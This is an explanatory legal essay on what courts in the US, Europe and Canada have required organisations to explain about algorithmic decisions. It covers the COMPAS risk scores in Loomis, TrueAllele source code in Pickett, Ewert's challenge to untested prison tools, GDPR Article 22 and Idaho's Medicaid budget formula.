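# What court cases over algorithmic decisions show about the explanations regulators will accept

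## What counts as an explanation, and who is owed one

Algorithmic decisions are decisions about people that software makes or shapes. Public agencies use software to set benefits and look for fraud, judges consult risk scores at sentencing, lenders score applicants, and ride-hailing companies block drivers flagged by fraud-detection software. Since 2016, courts in the United States, Europe, Canada and Australia have had to decide what the organisation behind such a decision must tell the affected person, the judge or the supervising authority. Their answers now also matter to developers of frontier AI systems (general-purpose models at or near the most capable available, and products that run on them), because new laws require those developers to report serious incidents.

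"Explanation" covers several different things in these disputes, and people often ask for one and receive another. Suppose a state agency pays a man a disability benefit of $900 a month. After his yearly review a program rescores his file, and the agency cuts the payment to $600. He had left question 7 of the review form, about climbing stairs, blank. Since a software update in March the program has treated a blank answer as "no difficulty", and nobody at the agency has noticed. He asks for an explanation, and the agency could truthfully give him any of these:

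| Kind of explanation | What he would receive | Who usually asks for it |
|---|---|---|
| Decision-level explanation: why the system gave this result in this person's case | His score fell from 62 to 48, mainly because his file shows no difficulty with stairs | The affected person, and a judge hearing the appeal |
| System-level explanation: how the system works in general (its data, rules, purpose and tested accuracy) | The program adds up points from twelve questions, and each band of points carries a fixed payment | Regulators, the public, and judges reviewing the whole scheme |
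| Source code: the program as its programmers wrote it | Several thousand lines of code | Expert witnesses, researchers and campaign groups |
| Validation evidence: test results showing how often the system is right, for which people and for which use | On 4,000 past files the program agreed with a panel of doctors 91% of the time | Regulators, and judges deciding whether to rely on a score |
| Root cause analysis: an investigation that traces a failure back to the conditions that produced it | The March update, and the lack of any test for blank answers | Regulators after a failure, and the agency itself |

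The decision-level explanation is the one he can use at once. He knows that he struggles with stairs, so he can see the error and object. Lawyers call this contestability, meaning that an affected person can in practice find an error and have the decision changed. The general rules would not show him that anything had gone wrong. The 91% figure would not either, because he could be one of the other 9%, and if the agency ran its tests before March, the figure describes the wrong program. The source code contains the fault, but only an expert with time and some idea of where to look would find it. A root cause analysis would help him too, though it matters more to everyone else who left question 7 blank and never complained.

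Engineers have built tools that explain individual decisions made by models too complex to read directly. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, describes the main types. Factor attribution ranks or weights the inputs by how much each affected the result. It might show, for example, that an applicant's age of 55 contributed 40% towards a refusal of credit. Some tools produce these rankings or weights by building a simpler "surrogate" model that approximates the complex one. A counterfactual explanation states what would have had to be different for the result to change. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, gave it this general form: the system returned score *p* because the variables *V* had the values (*v*₁, *v*₂, …); if *V* had instead had the values (*v*₁′, *v*₂′, …), with all other variables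 constant, the system would have returned *p*′. In their example, a loan applicant with an income of £30,000 was refused but would have got the loan with an income of £45,000.

Counterfactual explanations appeal to companies because they can give them without revealing how the model works. But many counterfactuals are true of any one decision, and Wachter and colleagues point out that the smallest change that would reverse it may be one the person cannot make. For example, a loan applicant might be told that they would have been approved if they were younger.

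Wachter and colleagues also separated three reasons a person might want an explanation: to understand the decision, to contest it, or to get a different result next time. They observed that engineers had mostly wanted explanations for debugging and for seeing which inputs matter, while lawyers wanted to test whether a decision was lawful. Górski goes further and argues that even a clear technical account lacks a legal justification. In the disability case, if the agency reports that question 7 accounts for 70% of the fall in the man's score, he still does not know whether the statute allows the agency to count stairs.

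Much of the litigation rests on three legal bases, and they pull towards different kinds of explanation.

### Due process in the United States

The US Constitution forbids government to take a person's liberty or property without due process of law, meaning fair procedure. The rule binds public bodies but not private companies. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court considered the case of New York City residents whose welfare payments had been stopped or were about to be. It required officials to give recipients notice detailing the reasons and a chance to answer in person before payments ended. The decision-maker then had to state the reasons and the evidence relied on, though not in a full opinion. The Court thought these rights important because officials might have the facts wrong or might have misapplied the rules to them. Someone facing a software decision needs an explanation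 of that particular decision to catch the first kind of mistake, and the general rules as well to catch the second.

How much procedure is due depends on a test from the US Supreme Court's *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). A court weighs:

1. the private interest that the official action will affect;
2. the risk that the existing procedure will wrongly take that interest away, and the probable value of additional or substitute safeguards;
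3. the government's interest, including the money and administrative work that those safeguards would cost.

This is close to a cost-benefit calculation. A safeguard is worth requiring if the errors it would prevent, weighted by what people stand to lose, matter more than the burden it imposes. In software cases, the safeguard is often disclosure.

State officials ended Eldridge's disability benefits on the basis of a questionnaire and medical reports. He wanted a hearing before the payments stopped, and he lost. The Court thought a hearing would add little where the evidence was mostly medical paperwork, and it noted that this benefit, unlike welfare, did not depend on financial need. But the procedure it approved included a statement of reasons, a summary of the evidence, access to the file for his representative and an opportunity to reply, so the case offers little support to an agency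 that gives no reasons.

The Court wrote that the risk of error in "the generality of cases, not the rare exceptions" shapes the rules of due process, which favours a program that is right about most people and badly wrong about a few. The parties put the share of decisions reversed on appeal anywhere from 3.3% to 58.6%, depending on which decisions they counted, and the Court declined to treat such numbers as controlling. An agency that defends its program with a single accuracy figure should expect the same dispute over which decisions to count. Mashaw, in *The Supreme Court's Due Process Calculus for Administrative Adjudication*, objected more broadly that the test attends to technique and neglects the values due process serves. For instance, a person's interest in hearing the reasons even when they would change nothing doesn't fit comfortably under any of the three factors.

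### Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights

Article 8 protects private and family life, home and correspondence, mainly against the state. The European Court of Human Rights' *Guide on Article 8 of the Convention* (2024) sets out three questions for any interference by a public authority.

The measure must first be in accordance with the law. This requires more than a statute, because the law must also be accessible, clear and foreseeable in its effects, and must define how much discretion officials have. Failing this test settles the case without the other two. Second, the measure must pursue a legitimate aim, such as public safety or the country's economic wellbeing. Governments usually pass this test quickly. Third, the measure must be "necessary in a democratic society", which is a stricter standard than "useful", "reasonable" or "desirable". There must be a pressing social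 need, the state's reasons must be relevant and sufficient, and the measure must be proportionate to its aim. National authorities get some latitude (the "margin of appreciation"), but the state must demonstrate the need.

Article 8 contains no express right to an explanation, but the Strasbourg Court has required that the process leading to an interference be fair and involve the person concerned. The burden of proof probably matters more for software, because a government that will not describe how its system works, or how well, will struggle to show that the intrusion is proportionate. The proportionality test therefore elicits explanations of the whole system and evidence validating it. It can also invalidate an entire scheme, whereas courts use the *Mathews* test to decide what procedure to add to one. A state may still apply a general measure to predefined situations even when some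 individuals fare badly, although the Court has not accepted this where people would lose their only home.

### Articles 13 to 15 and 22 of the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied across the EU since May 2018 and covers both companies and public bodies. Its duties fall on the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data. Articles 13, 14 and 15 all require the controller to disclose that automated decision-making exists and to give "meaningful information about the logic involved", along with the significance and expected consequences for the person. The articles apply at different moments. Article 13 covers data collected from the person and requires disclosure when the controller obtains the data, according to the text reprinted in the Romanian data protection authority's *Rights of the data subjects*. Article 14 covers data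 from other sources. Article 15 lets the person ask for the information, often after a refusal.

Those duties refer to Article 22, which gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects for them or "similarly significantly affects" them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and lays down safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. In the contract and consent cases, the controller must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Stricter conditions apply to decisions based on sensitive data, such as health data, and would cover the disability score.

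Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) recounts how the EU's data protection authorities decided in 2017 that human involvement must be meaningful, "not a token review", so Article 22 still applies if an official simply approves every score. The authorities also read the article as a prohibition, which applies whether or not anyone invokes it. If a caseworker does weigh the man's file, however, Article 22 no longer applies, and neither does the clearest duty to explain the logic. (Articles 13 to 15 require the information "at least" for solely automated decisions, so it is arguable that other decisions require it too.) The man could still demand a copy of his data.

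Lawyers argued for years over whether these articles create a right to an explanation, since the word appears in the regulation's preamble but not in the articles themselves. Wachter and colleagues thought in 2017 that no binding right existed. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, has since found one in Article 15 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

The legislation is not settled either. In February 2026, the United Kingdom replaced its version of Article 22 with rules that permit most significant automated decisions, subject to safeguards. The European Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal would move Article 22 away from a prohibition with limited exceptions, according to the campaign group EDRi (2026). A compromise draft from the Council, where member states' governments negotiate, appeared to drop that change, according to EDRi's *Assessment of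 the first draft* (March 2026).

### What courts and regulators each do

A court decides whether an organisation met its legal duty to a particular person, based on the claims and evidence the parties bring. A regulator supervises a whole field by publishing guidance, investigating without waiting for a lawsuit, ordering changes and often imposing fines. Article 58 of the GDPR lets a data protection authority obtain all the information it needs for its tasks, including material that no claimant will ever see.

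A judgment limits what a regulator may accept, but it is a poor guide to what the regulator will demand. If a court has ruled that a bare formula is not an explanation, a regulator cannot approve one, but it can still ask for accuracy tests by age group that no judge has mentioned. A regulator's expectations can also change when the law does not. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) describes how the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued circulars in 2022 and 2023 telling lenders that a complex model does not excuse them from giving reasons, then withdrew the circulars on 12 May 2025. The statutory duty to give reasons remained. Regulators also influence courts. The CJEU relied on the data protection authorities' guidelines when it interpreted Article 15. *The Right to an Explanation in Practice* (Metikoš and Ausloos,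 2025) accordingly draws on cases before both courts and regulators.

The *Dun & Bradstreet* case shows that institutions can disagree about whether a company has explained enough. A mobile operator refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit assessment. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the scoring company to explain the logic. The company sued, and in October 2019 a federal court found that it had broken the GDPR. The City of Vienna had to enforce that ruling but declined to, so the woman still had no explanation. The city thought the company had already explained enough, although the company had added nothing since the judgment.

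### Trade secrets and confidential review

The company argued, as companies usually do, that its method was a trade secret. EU law defines a trade secret as information that people in the relevant circles do not generally know or have ready access to, that has commercial value because it is secret, and that its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep secret. A scoring formula can easily qualify. Public agencies face the same problem when they license software from a vendor and cannot, or say they cannot, disclose how it works.

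The usual compromise is confidential review, in which the company discloses the protected material to a court, an authority or an expert bound to confidentiality instead of to the public or the other party. In litigation over the misuse of trade secrets, the EU's trade secrets directive lets a judge publish a redacted judgment and restrict access to documents and hearings to a few people, who must include at least one individual from each side and that side's lawyers. For explanations under the GDPR, the CJEU requires a controller that claims secrecy to give the material to the authority or court, which then decides case by case how much the person may see. National law cannot replace that decision with a general exclusion for trade secrets.

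Metikoš (2025), in *A Procedural Sedative*, doubts that this will work well, because the authorities are already overloaded and a referral gives companies an easy way to delay. Metikoš also objects that the GDPR guarantees an explanation but not an accurate one, and that outsiders who cannot see the technical material have little chance of telling whether an explanation is accurate. Confidential review could answer the second objection, but only if the reviewer tests the system as well as ruling on secrecy. In the disability case, an expert would find the fault in an afternoon by running a few forms with blank answers, but would not find it if their only task were to decide whether the code is a trade secret.

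Who the reviewer works for also matters. Eldridge could not personally read the medical reports in his file, but any representative he chose could, even a friend or relative, so the US Supreme Court considered the restriction insignificant. A court-appointed expert who reads source code does not represent the claimant, and may never speak to the claimant about errors in the form.

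## The Loomis case and secret risk scores in criminal justice

In early 2013, prosecutors in La Crosse, Wisconsin, charged Eric Loomis with five offences over a drive-by shooting in which they said he had driven the car. Loomis said he had driven it only after the shooting, and he pleaded guilty to two of the lesser charges: trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. The prosecutors dropped the other three, but the plea agreement let the judge take them into account at sentencing.

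The judge ordered a background report, which came with results from COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), a program the company Northpointe designed to help prison and probation staff place offenders, supervise them and plan their treatment. Part of the program estimates the risk that a person will reoffend. Loomis objected to its use at sentencing, and the Supreme Court of Wisconsin decided his case, *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis*, in 2016. According to *Algorithmic Injustice* (Freeman, 2016), no court had previously ruled on whether the US Constitution allows risk scores at sentencing.

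### What Loomis could see

Loomis received the same COMPAS report as the judge. It showed three bars, each on a scale from 1 to 10, for his risk of reoffending before trial, of reoffending at all and of reoffending violently. All three were high. The report also listed 21 questions about his criminal history with the answers, which included 12 earlier arrests and at least five returns to custody while on parole.

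Loomis could not see how much each answer counted or how the program turned the answers into a score, because Northpointe treated both as trade secrets. Freeman reconstructs part of the method from the company's guide. The full survey has 137 questions, covering family, friends, work, anger and attitudes as well as crime. The program computes a raw score and ranks it against a "norm group" of other offenders. A score of 1 puts someone in the lowest tenth of that group and a score of 10 in the highest. An 8 therefore means that about 70% of the norm group had lower raw scores, not that the person has an 80% chance of reoffending. If most of the norm group were unlikely to reoffend, a person with an 8 might be fairly unlikely to reoffend too.

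The background report warned that the scores were not intended to decide how severe a sentence should be or whether someone should go to prison. The prosecutor cited them as a reason for the sentence anyway. The judge told Loomis that COMPAS had identified him as a high risk to the community, and ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, his record under supervision and the risk scores. Loomis got six years in prison and five under supervision. The judge refused his request for a new sentencing hearing and said the sentence would have been "exactly the same" without COMPAS.

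### Three arguments and the court's answers

Loomis argued first that secrecy denied him his due process right to a sentence based on accurate information. In *Gardner v. Florida* (1977), the US Supreme Court found a due process violation where a judge had imposed a death sentence based partly on pages of a report that the defence never saw. A Wisconsin appeal court ruled similarly in 1989 for a man who was not allowed to read his own background report. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin accepted that the right existed but thought the comparison with these cases imperfect, because Loomis had seen everything the judge saw. He could check the 21 answers and argue that other facts about him showed the scores were wrong.

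The court then looked at validation evidence, which was mixed. Researchers in New York had found the accuracy of COMPAS satisfactory. In 2007, reviewers for California's prison system found no sound evidence that it predicted reoffending among the state's inmates. A 2010 California study found that the general scale scored 0.70, the conventional standard for accuracy, but the violence scale scored lower. A score of 0.70 means that a randomly chosen reoffender is rated riskier than a randomly chosen non-reoffender 70% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Wisconsin had adopted COMPAS statewide in 2012 without completing a study of its own population. The justices wrote that they were "not in a position to evaluate" the science.

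Loomis's second argument was that COMPAS predicts the behaviour of groups, whereas a defendant has a right to an individual sentence. Northpointe acknowledged in its guide that the scores were based on group behaviour. Wisconsin's corrections department noted that a young, unemployed person with an early first arrest and past failures on supervision would score medium or high for violence even without ever having committed a violent offence. The department expected its staff to disagree with the program in about 10% of cases. The court replied that a score would threaten individual sentencing only if it were the determining factor. It reasoned that a score considered alongside other factors gave the judge more information, and it expected judges to disregard scores that did not fit the defendant.

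Loomis's third argument concerned gender, and because COMPAS was secret, the parties could not agree on how the program used it. Loomis believed COMPAS treated being male as a risk factor. The state said it gave everyone the same assessment and then ranked men against men and women against women. The first method would probably raise a man's score, and the second would probably lower it, because men reoffend more often than women. The court considered it unnecessary to decide which account was true. It reasoned that if using gender makes the scores more accurate, it benefits defendants too. Three paragraphs later it concluded that the use of gender in COMPAS does promote accuracy, but nothing in between establishes this for COMPAS itself. The court also found that Loomis had not shown that the judge relied on gender, which is a stronger ground for rejecting his argument.

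### The cautions and the limits

Loomis lost, and no justice dissented. But the court restricted how judges may use COMPAS. They may not use a score to decide whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence is, and it may not be the determining factor in whether someone can live safely under supervision in the community. The judge must also explain the other factors that independently support the sentence. Every background report with a COMPAS assessment must set out these limits, together with five cautions:

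- Northpointe has invoked trade secrecy to withhold how the program weighs factors and calculates scores.
- The scores rest on group data, so they identify high-risk groups and not particular high-risk individuals.
- Some studies have raised questions about whether COMPAS disproportionately classifies minority offenders as higher risk.
- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody has completed a validation study for Wisconsin. Such tools need constant monitoring and adjustment as populations change.
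- Northpointe developed COMPAS for the corrections department's decisions on treatment, supervision and parole, and not for sentencing.

The limits are harder to apply than they look. A judge may still consider a score when deciding whether to divert a low-risk offender from prison, or whether someone can be supervised safely in the community. For a defendant like Loomis, who faced either probation or prison, this is very close to using the score to decide whether to incarcerate him.

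Chief Justice Roggensack, concurring, tried to clarify the rule by saying that judges may consider a score but would violate due process by relying on it. Justice Abrahamson wanted judges to state on the record the tool's strengths, weaknesses and relevance to the case. She also reported that at oral argument the justices had repeatedly asked both sides how COMPAS worked and got few answers. Northpointe had offered to file a brief, and the court refused without giving a reason, although Abrahamson wrote that it needed all the help it could get.

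In 2017 the US Supreme Court declined to hear Loomis's appeal. That left the state court's ruling in force without endorsing it, so the case did not settle the question nationally.

### Warnings in place of access

The court hoped the cautions would help judges decide how much weight to give a score. A comment in the *Harvard Law Review*, also titled *State v. Loomis*, argues that the cautions cannot do this because they mention criticisms without indicating how strong they are. Judges, it argues, have no way to find out. It adds that judges are under pressure to use such tools, and that people tend to "anchor" on a number once they see it, even if the evidence behind it is weak.

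The caution about minority offenders refers to work by the news organisation ProPublica, which followed more than 7,000 people arrested in Florida. Freeman reports that, among those who did not reoffend within two years, COMPAS had wrongly labelled 44.9% of black defendants and 23.5% of white defendants as higher risk. Northpointe replied that its software was unbiased. Each side can be right by its own measure of bias.

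Suppose a program assesses two groups of 1,000 people each, and 500 people in the first group and 300 in the second will reoffend. In each group, the program flags 60% of the future reoffenders, and 60% of the people it flags reoffend, so a flag is equally reliable in both. It therefore flags 500 people in the first group, 200 of them wrongly, and 300 in the second, 120 of them wrongly. The program thus wrongly flags 40% of the people who would not reoffend in the first group (200 of 500), but only 17% in the second (120 of 700). A judge who cares about what a flag predicts should treat it the same way in both groups, but one who cares about who is wrongly flagged has reason to object to it. The caution required in Loomis includes neither such figures nor guidance on which of these concerns matters at sentencing.

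The evidence that judges will ignore the cautions is weaker. Freeman points to "automation bias", the tendency to trust a computer's answer even after it has proved unreliable, and cites an experiment in which people in a fire drill followed a robot that had visibly led them the wrong way. This is suggestive, but judges reading a report are in a very different situation. A direct test would be to give judges the same case with and without the cautions and compare their sentences.

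The best defence of the ruling is that even a mediocre score, presented with its defects disclosed, might well improve on what judges did before. Judges have always predicted reoffending, and the Supreme Court of Wisconsin observed that decisions about treatment and supervision often rested on a judge's intuition or an officer's usual practice. Nobody has validated that intuition or can inspect how a judge weighs the factors behind it. Loomis also had a weak case on the facts. His lawyer conceded that there would have been no challenge to the sentence if COMPAS had not been mentioned. Under the *Mathews* test, disclosure has little value if it would not change the outcome.

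This defence depends on the judge's assurance that COMPAS made no difference to the sentence. The judge had cited the scores when imposing the sentence and gave the assurance later, while defending it. A judge who has anchored on a score may not know it. The defence also works only where the score had no effect. The court allows scores to carry some weight, so secrecy still matters for a defendant whose sentence changes because of one.

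### Checking the answers and contesting the score

The court's answer on secrecy depends on defendants being able to contest the result by checking the inputs. Citron objected in *(Un)Fairness of Risk Scores in Criminal Sentencing*, on the day of the ruling, that even a defendant who had an accurate criminal record to hand would struggle to challenge a score, because the defence did not know how much the record counted.

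Northpointe had published the form of its violence scale, which Freeman reproduces. With the weights numbered for clarity, it is:

risk = (*w*₁ × age) + (*w*₂ × age at arrest) + (*w*₃ × history of violence) + (*w*₄ × vocation and education) + (*w*₅ × history of noncompliance)

The company did not publish the weights. Suppose the file overstates a defendant's history of noncompliance. Correcting it might move him from high risk to medium if *w*₅, the weight on that history, is large, but would change nothing if the weight is tiny. Because he doesn't know the weight, he can't show the judge that the error matters. He also can't object that a weight is unreasonable, for example that the program penalises poor schooling almost as heavily as past violence.

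Checking inputs catches errors in the data, such as another man's arrest in the file, but misses faults in the scoring. In the disability example, the man could have confirmed that his file correctly showed question 7 as blank, and his payment would still have been wrong.

Freeman proposed that Wisconsin make open source code a condition of Northpointe's contract, or else give an outside auditor access to test the program's validity repeatedly. Citron had also suggested auditing, along with training for judges. Freeman would have preferred to suspend the use of COMPAS at sentencing, and concedes that open code would not fix a biased algorithm. An auditor bound to confidentiality would at least have answered Northpointe's commercial objection, but the Wisconsin opinion does not discuss confidential review. This may be partly because Loomis argued that judges should never consider COMPAS at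 sentencing, however much the company disclosed.

### Source code for the defence in New Jersey

A New Jersey court did order confidential review five years later. In April 2017, police in Jersey City saw two men fire into a crowd, killing one person and wounding a ten-year-old girl. They arrested Corey Pickett nearby and found a revolver and a ski mask along his escape route. Ordinary DNA analysis linked him to the mask but could not interpret the traces on the gun, so the state sent the data to the company Cybergenetics. Its program, TrueAllele, linked him to the revolver as well.

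TrueAllele interprets small or mixed DNA samples by calculating a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the data if the suspect contributed DNA divided by the probability if an unrelated person did instead. Before a jury could hear this evidence, the judge had to decide whether the relevant scientific fields generally accepted the method. Pickett's lawyers asked for the source code to contest that acceptance. The company offered to let their expert view the code under supervision, taking only handwritten notes and accepting automatic liability of $1 million for any breach. Its co-founder, Mark Perlin, estimated that a person would need about eight and a half years to read the 170,000 lines of code.

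The trial judge refused the defence request for the code, but in *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021), the Superior Court of New Jersey's Appellate Division reversed the refusal. It required the state to produce the code, testing records, bug reports and change logs under a protective order that would keep them confidential. A defendant must first show a particular need. Judges consider whether there is a rational basis for disclosure, including support from an expert; how specific the request is; how to protect the company's secrets; and any other factor unique to the case. Pickett's expert had filed a 24-page declaration explaining what he needed and why he had to run the code as well as read it.

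The state had pointed to 36 validation studies, but the court wanted more. Only seven had appeared in peer-reviewed journals, and Perlin was an author of six and had advised on the seventh. None examined whether the code correctly carried out the published method. TrueAllele is also harder to validate than a breathalyser, because scientists can compare a breathalyser reading with a blood test, but a likelihood ratio has no independently known true value. Eighteen courts had already refused access to TrueAllele's code, but the New Jersey judges were not persuaded, because the later rulings relied on a 2012 decision that had accepted Perlin's testimony.

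The judges also relied on failures in two similar programs, FST and STRmix. The authorities had used New York's FST in thousands of prosecutions before reviewers of its code found that it silently dropped some data from its calculation. STRmix supports the ruling less well. At the start of the opinion, the judges attribute the discovery of its errors to the release of its code, but they later acknowledge that testing had exposed them first. Scientific guidelines for this kind of software also call for testing but not code review. The case for reading the code therefore depends mainly on FST, though an outside expert who can run the program should be able to find both kinds of fault.

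*Pickett* is consistent with *Loomis* because the two cases concerned different stages of a criminal case. The New Jersey court was deciding whether a jury could hear scientific evidence, and the rules that require a judge to check the reliability of such evidence do not apply at sentencing in Wisconsin. Still, it is odd that a defendant can get more help testing software that may convict him than software that may lengthen his sentence. The *Pickett* court gave the defense's expert the means to test whether TrueAllele was reliable. It did not rule that the software was unreliable or release the code to the public.

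### Untested tools in Canadian prisons

Jeffrey Ewert, who is Métis (one of Canada's Indigenous peoples), was serving two life sentences and had spent more than 30 years in federal custody. The prison service used five psychological and statistical tools to assess his psychopathy and his risk of reoffending. Their developers had built and tested them mostly on non-Indigenous people. Ewert argued that the service could not use the tools on Indigenous prisoners without evidence that they worked for those prisoners. He did not ask for the tools' code or weights.

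The Supreme Court of Canada decided *Ewert v. Canada* (2018) under a statute that requires the prison service to take "all reasonable steps" to ensure that its information about offenders is as accurate as possible. Seven of the nine judges held that test scores count as such information, partly because the tools were useful only if they could be scientifically validated. They also held that the service had not taken reasonable steps, because it had long known of concerns about cultural bias and kept using the tools without checking them, even though research was feasible. The Yellowhead Institute (2018), a First Nations-led research centre, reports that the service said in 2005 that it would do the research but never completed it.

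The two dissenting judges in the Canadian case read the same duty as requiring the service to record each score correctly, but not to show that the test was any good. The Wisconsin court gave Loomis something similar when it told him he could check his answers. Neither tool had been validated for the people concerned. The Canadian court held that this was a breach of the law, while the Wisconsin court only required a written caution to mention it.

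Much of the difference comes from the burden of proof. Ewert also claimed that the tools violated his constitutional rights to liberty and equality, and all nine judges rejected those claims. He had no evidence that the tools overestimated the risk posed by Indigenous prisoners, and he could hardly have had any without the research. Under the statute, he only had to show that the service had good reason to investigate and had not.

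Ewert could not have learned from even a perfect validation study why he had scored as he did. The ruling also did not change his position in prison. According to the court's plain-language summary, *Ewert v. Canada (Correctional Service)* (2018), he won a declaration that the service had broken the law, but he would still have to go back to court to challenge any decision it had made about him using the scores.

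## Home-care hours and teacher ratings in US courts

The Wisconsin court left Loomis to check the answers behind his risk score, but in the same years other American judges asked more of public bodies that used formulas to set home-care budgets or rate teachers. People who challenge such a formula usually want some mix of reasons in the notice of the decision, the means to check the calculation, and proof that the tool is sound. An agency can supply one without the others. For example, a letter may give the true reason for a cut that a bad formula produced, and a teacher may be able to redo every step of the calculation even though the resulting rating is meaningless.

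| Dispute | Reasons in the notice | Means to check the calculation | Proof that the tool is sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho, home-care budgets | Required by preliminary injunction from 2012; upheld on appeal in 2015 | Scoring booklet: required at summary judgment in 2016. Formula and data: agreed judgment in 2016 | Plan for improvement and regular testing required at summary judgment in 2016 |
| Arkansas, home-care hours | Individual reasons not decided; final trial-court ruling in 2018 required public notice of the new method | Not decided | Not decided |
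| Houston, teacher ratings | Not a separate issue | Claim survived summary judgment in 2017, then settled | Claim failed at summary judgment in 2017 |

A preliminary injunction is a temporary order that a judge grants based partly on who is likely to win the case. Summary judgment comes later and decides claims without a trial when the important facts are not in real dispute.

### Idaho's budget tool

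Medicaid, the public health insurance for Americans on low incomes, pays for help at home for adults in Idaho with developmental disabilities who would otherwise qualify for an institution. Each year the state's health department sets a budget for each of the roughly 3,600 people in the scheme, who then choose services that fit within it. The U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016) describes the method. An assessor interviews the person and usually a relative or guardian, reads the medical records and ticks boxes on a six-page form. For using the toilet, the options are independent, supervision, assistance and total support. Software then converts the ticks into money:

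budget = constant + (amount for item 1) + (amount for item 2) + …

Some of the amounts are negative. One woman's calculation for 2011–12 started from a constant of $24,476.75. The software subtracted $3,190.68 for her age and added $8,881.87 for her living situation, which made $30,167.94 before her other adjustments.

The department had changed the formula in July 2011. According to the Ninth Circuit's federal appeal ruling in *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2015), it altered the weights, dropped the variable for needing help with mobility, added the variable for living situation, and lowered the constant from $54,965.65. Many budgets fell that autumn, some by as much as 42% according to the complaint published by the ACLU of Idaho (2019), the civil liberties group that represented the plaintiffs. The notices gave the new total and attributed it to the needs form and a review of the file, so someone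 whose mobility had not changed had no way of learning that the state no longer counted it.

When people asked for the method, the state called it a trade secret. The Associated Press (2016) reported that the state later offered to share the information if they signed a confidentiality agreement, but they refused and continued the lawsuit.

Twelve people sued in January 2012. Both sides accepted a preliminary injunction, under which the state restored the earlier budgets and could not cut them again until the court had approved a notice. The department's next draft notice explained in general terms how budgets were calculated, and attached the person's own form and calculation. The court rejected this draft because it still did not explain why the budget had changed. A correct calculation for this year does not show what differs from last year, and in 2011 the formula was different.

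The court rejected a second draft in 2014 and extended the injunction to everyone in the scheme. On appeal, the department argued that a lower budget takes nothing away until the state refuses a service, that nobody could expect a budget to last beyond its year, and that people could always appeal. The Ninth Circuit disagreed on each point. The budget capped what people could receive, so lowering it deprived them of property. The judges also wrote that it would be illogical for the existence of a hearing to remove the right to the notice people need to prepare for it. Due process requires reasons detailed enough for a person to "prepare a responsive defense". Because the case was at the preliminary stage, the judges decided only that the plaintiffs would probably win.

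A third draft, which the district court considered in 2016, came close. It had a box for the assessor to tick if she had "observed or verified" a change in the person's abilities. The judge objected that she could tick it after relying on someone else's comments, without disclosing them. A man whose notice gave "improved dressing" as the reason would then not know what evidence to dispute. The judge suggested separate boxes for observing and verifying, with a space to explain the verification. Both sides agreed that the notice need not attach the evidence.

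### What was wrong with the tool

Most of the 2016 ruling concerned the tool and the appeals meant to correct it. The department had started with 3,512 records and discarded about 1,300 as plainly wrong. Of the rest, 643 had Medicaid numbers that matched nothing in the state's systems, and others were incomplete or absurd, such as a budget of $24 million. The software ended up using 733 records, about 21% of the total. The department replied that this was still a statistically significant sample. The judge thought that so many known errors suggested there were others not yet found. The reply also has a statistical problem, since a large sample reduces the effect of chance but does not correct for records missing in a pattern. The department's own analyst had found one region substantially under-represented, apparently because its record-keeping had changed.

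The department itself estimated that the tool gave inadequate budgets to 10% to 15% of people. The department pointed out that the average person used less than their budget, and the judge answered that both could be true. *Mathews* favours tools that are right about most people, but the judge saw that hundreds of people lacked adequate care. He concluded that the state needed to test the tool and run an appeal process that could catch its errors.

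The department had never checked how many budgets were too low, and it had not recalculated the tool annually although it knew it should. A manager testified that the department had received legal advice to stop testing during the lawsuit. Staff had once reconsidered budgets by hand for people who sought a review, and 62% of those budgets rose, though people who seek a review presumably have more reason to complain than those who don't.

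On appeal, officials could raise a budget only for a person's "health and safety", a phrase nobody had defined, and they gave no reasons when they refused. Almost 39% of the people in the scheme had no legal guardian or conservator. When a lawyer asked the manager how the department made sure that people with nobody willing to help could appeal, she said she was not aware that it did anything.

The state also barred people from copying the assessor's scoring booklet or using it as evidence at a hearing, because the publisher feared lost sales and coaching for the test. They could only look at it. Assessors add up points across about 20 pages and copy the totals onto worksheets, and a few points can change a budget by thousands of dollars. Under the *Mathews* test, the judge found that the risk of error outweighed the publisher's interest. A protective order, and disclosure limited to the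 scoring pages and worksheets, could prevent most of the harm to the publisher.

The judge granted the plaintiffs summary judgment on these points and gave the department 90 days to file plans to:

- let people see the parts of the booklet they need to contest a cut, and use them on appeal;
- secure a commitment from a suitable helper for each person before confirming a cut;
- define "health and safety" and state what evidence would satisfy it;
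- improve the tool and test it regularly.

The experts disagreed about how to repair the old formula, and the judge asked both sides to work out a solution together rather than choosing a new one. Both sides agreed to make the formula public. The U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *Partial Declaratory Judgment* (2016) declared that anyone, in the scheme or not, may inspect and copy the budget models, software, supporting data and training manuals. It left the booklet to the separate ruling.

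### The missing manual

The state settled the remaining class-wide claims and promised a new tool, with a target date of 2019. Until then, people could keep their older budgets if those were higher. The state chose an assessment called the SIS-A and proposed a much more detailed notice than the one from 2011, which would list every interview item, the rating the person received and the key to the ratings.

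But assessors follow a manual to arrive at those ratings, and its publisher would not let participants see it. The plaintiffs' lawyers asked only that participants be able to see it on request after a cut, if they signed an acknowledgment of copyright. The publisher was already selling the manual on its website. In its *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2023), the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho refused to let the state withhold the manual. Without it, the assessment remained a "black box", and participants could not question assessors about whether they had applied the manual correctly. The court left open how much of the manual participants must see, and suggested that independent assessors with access to it might help them instead.

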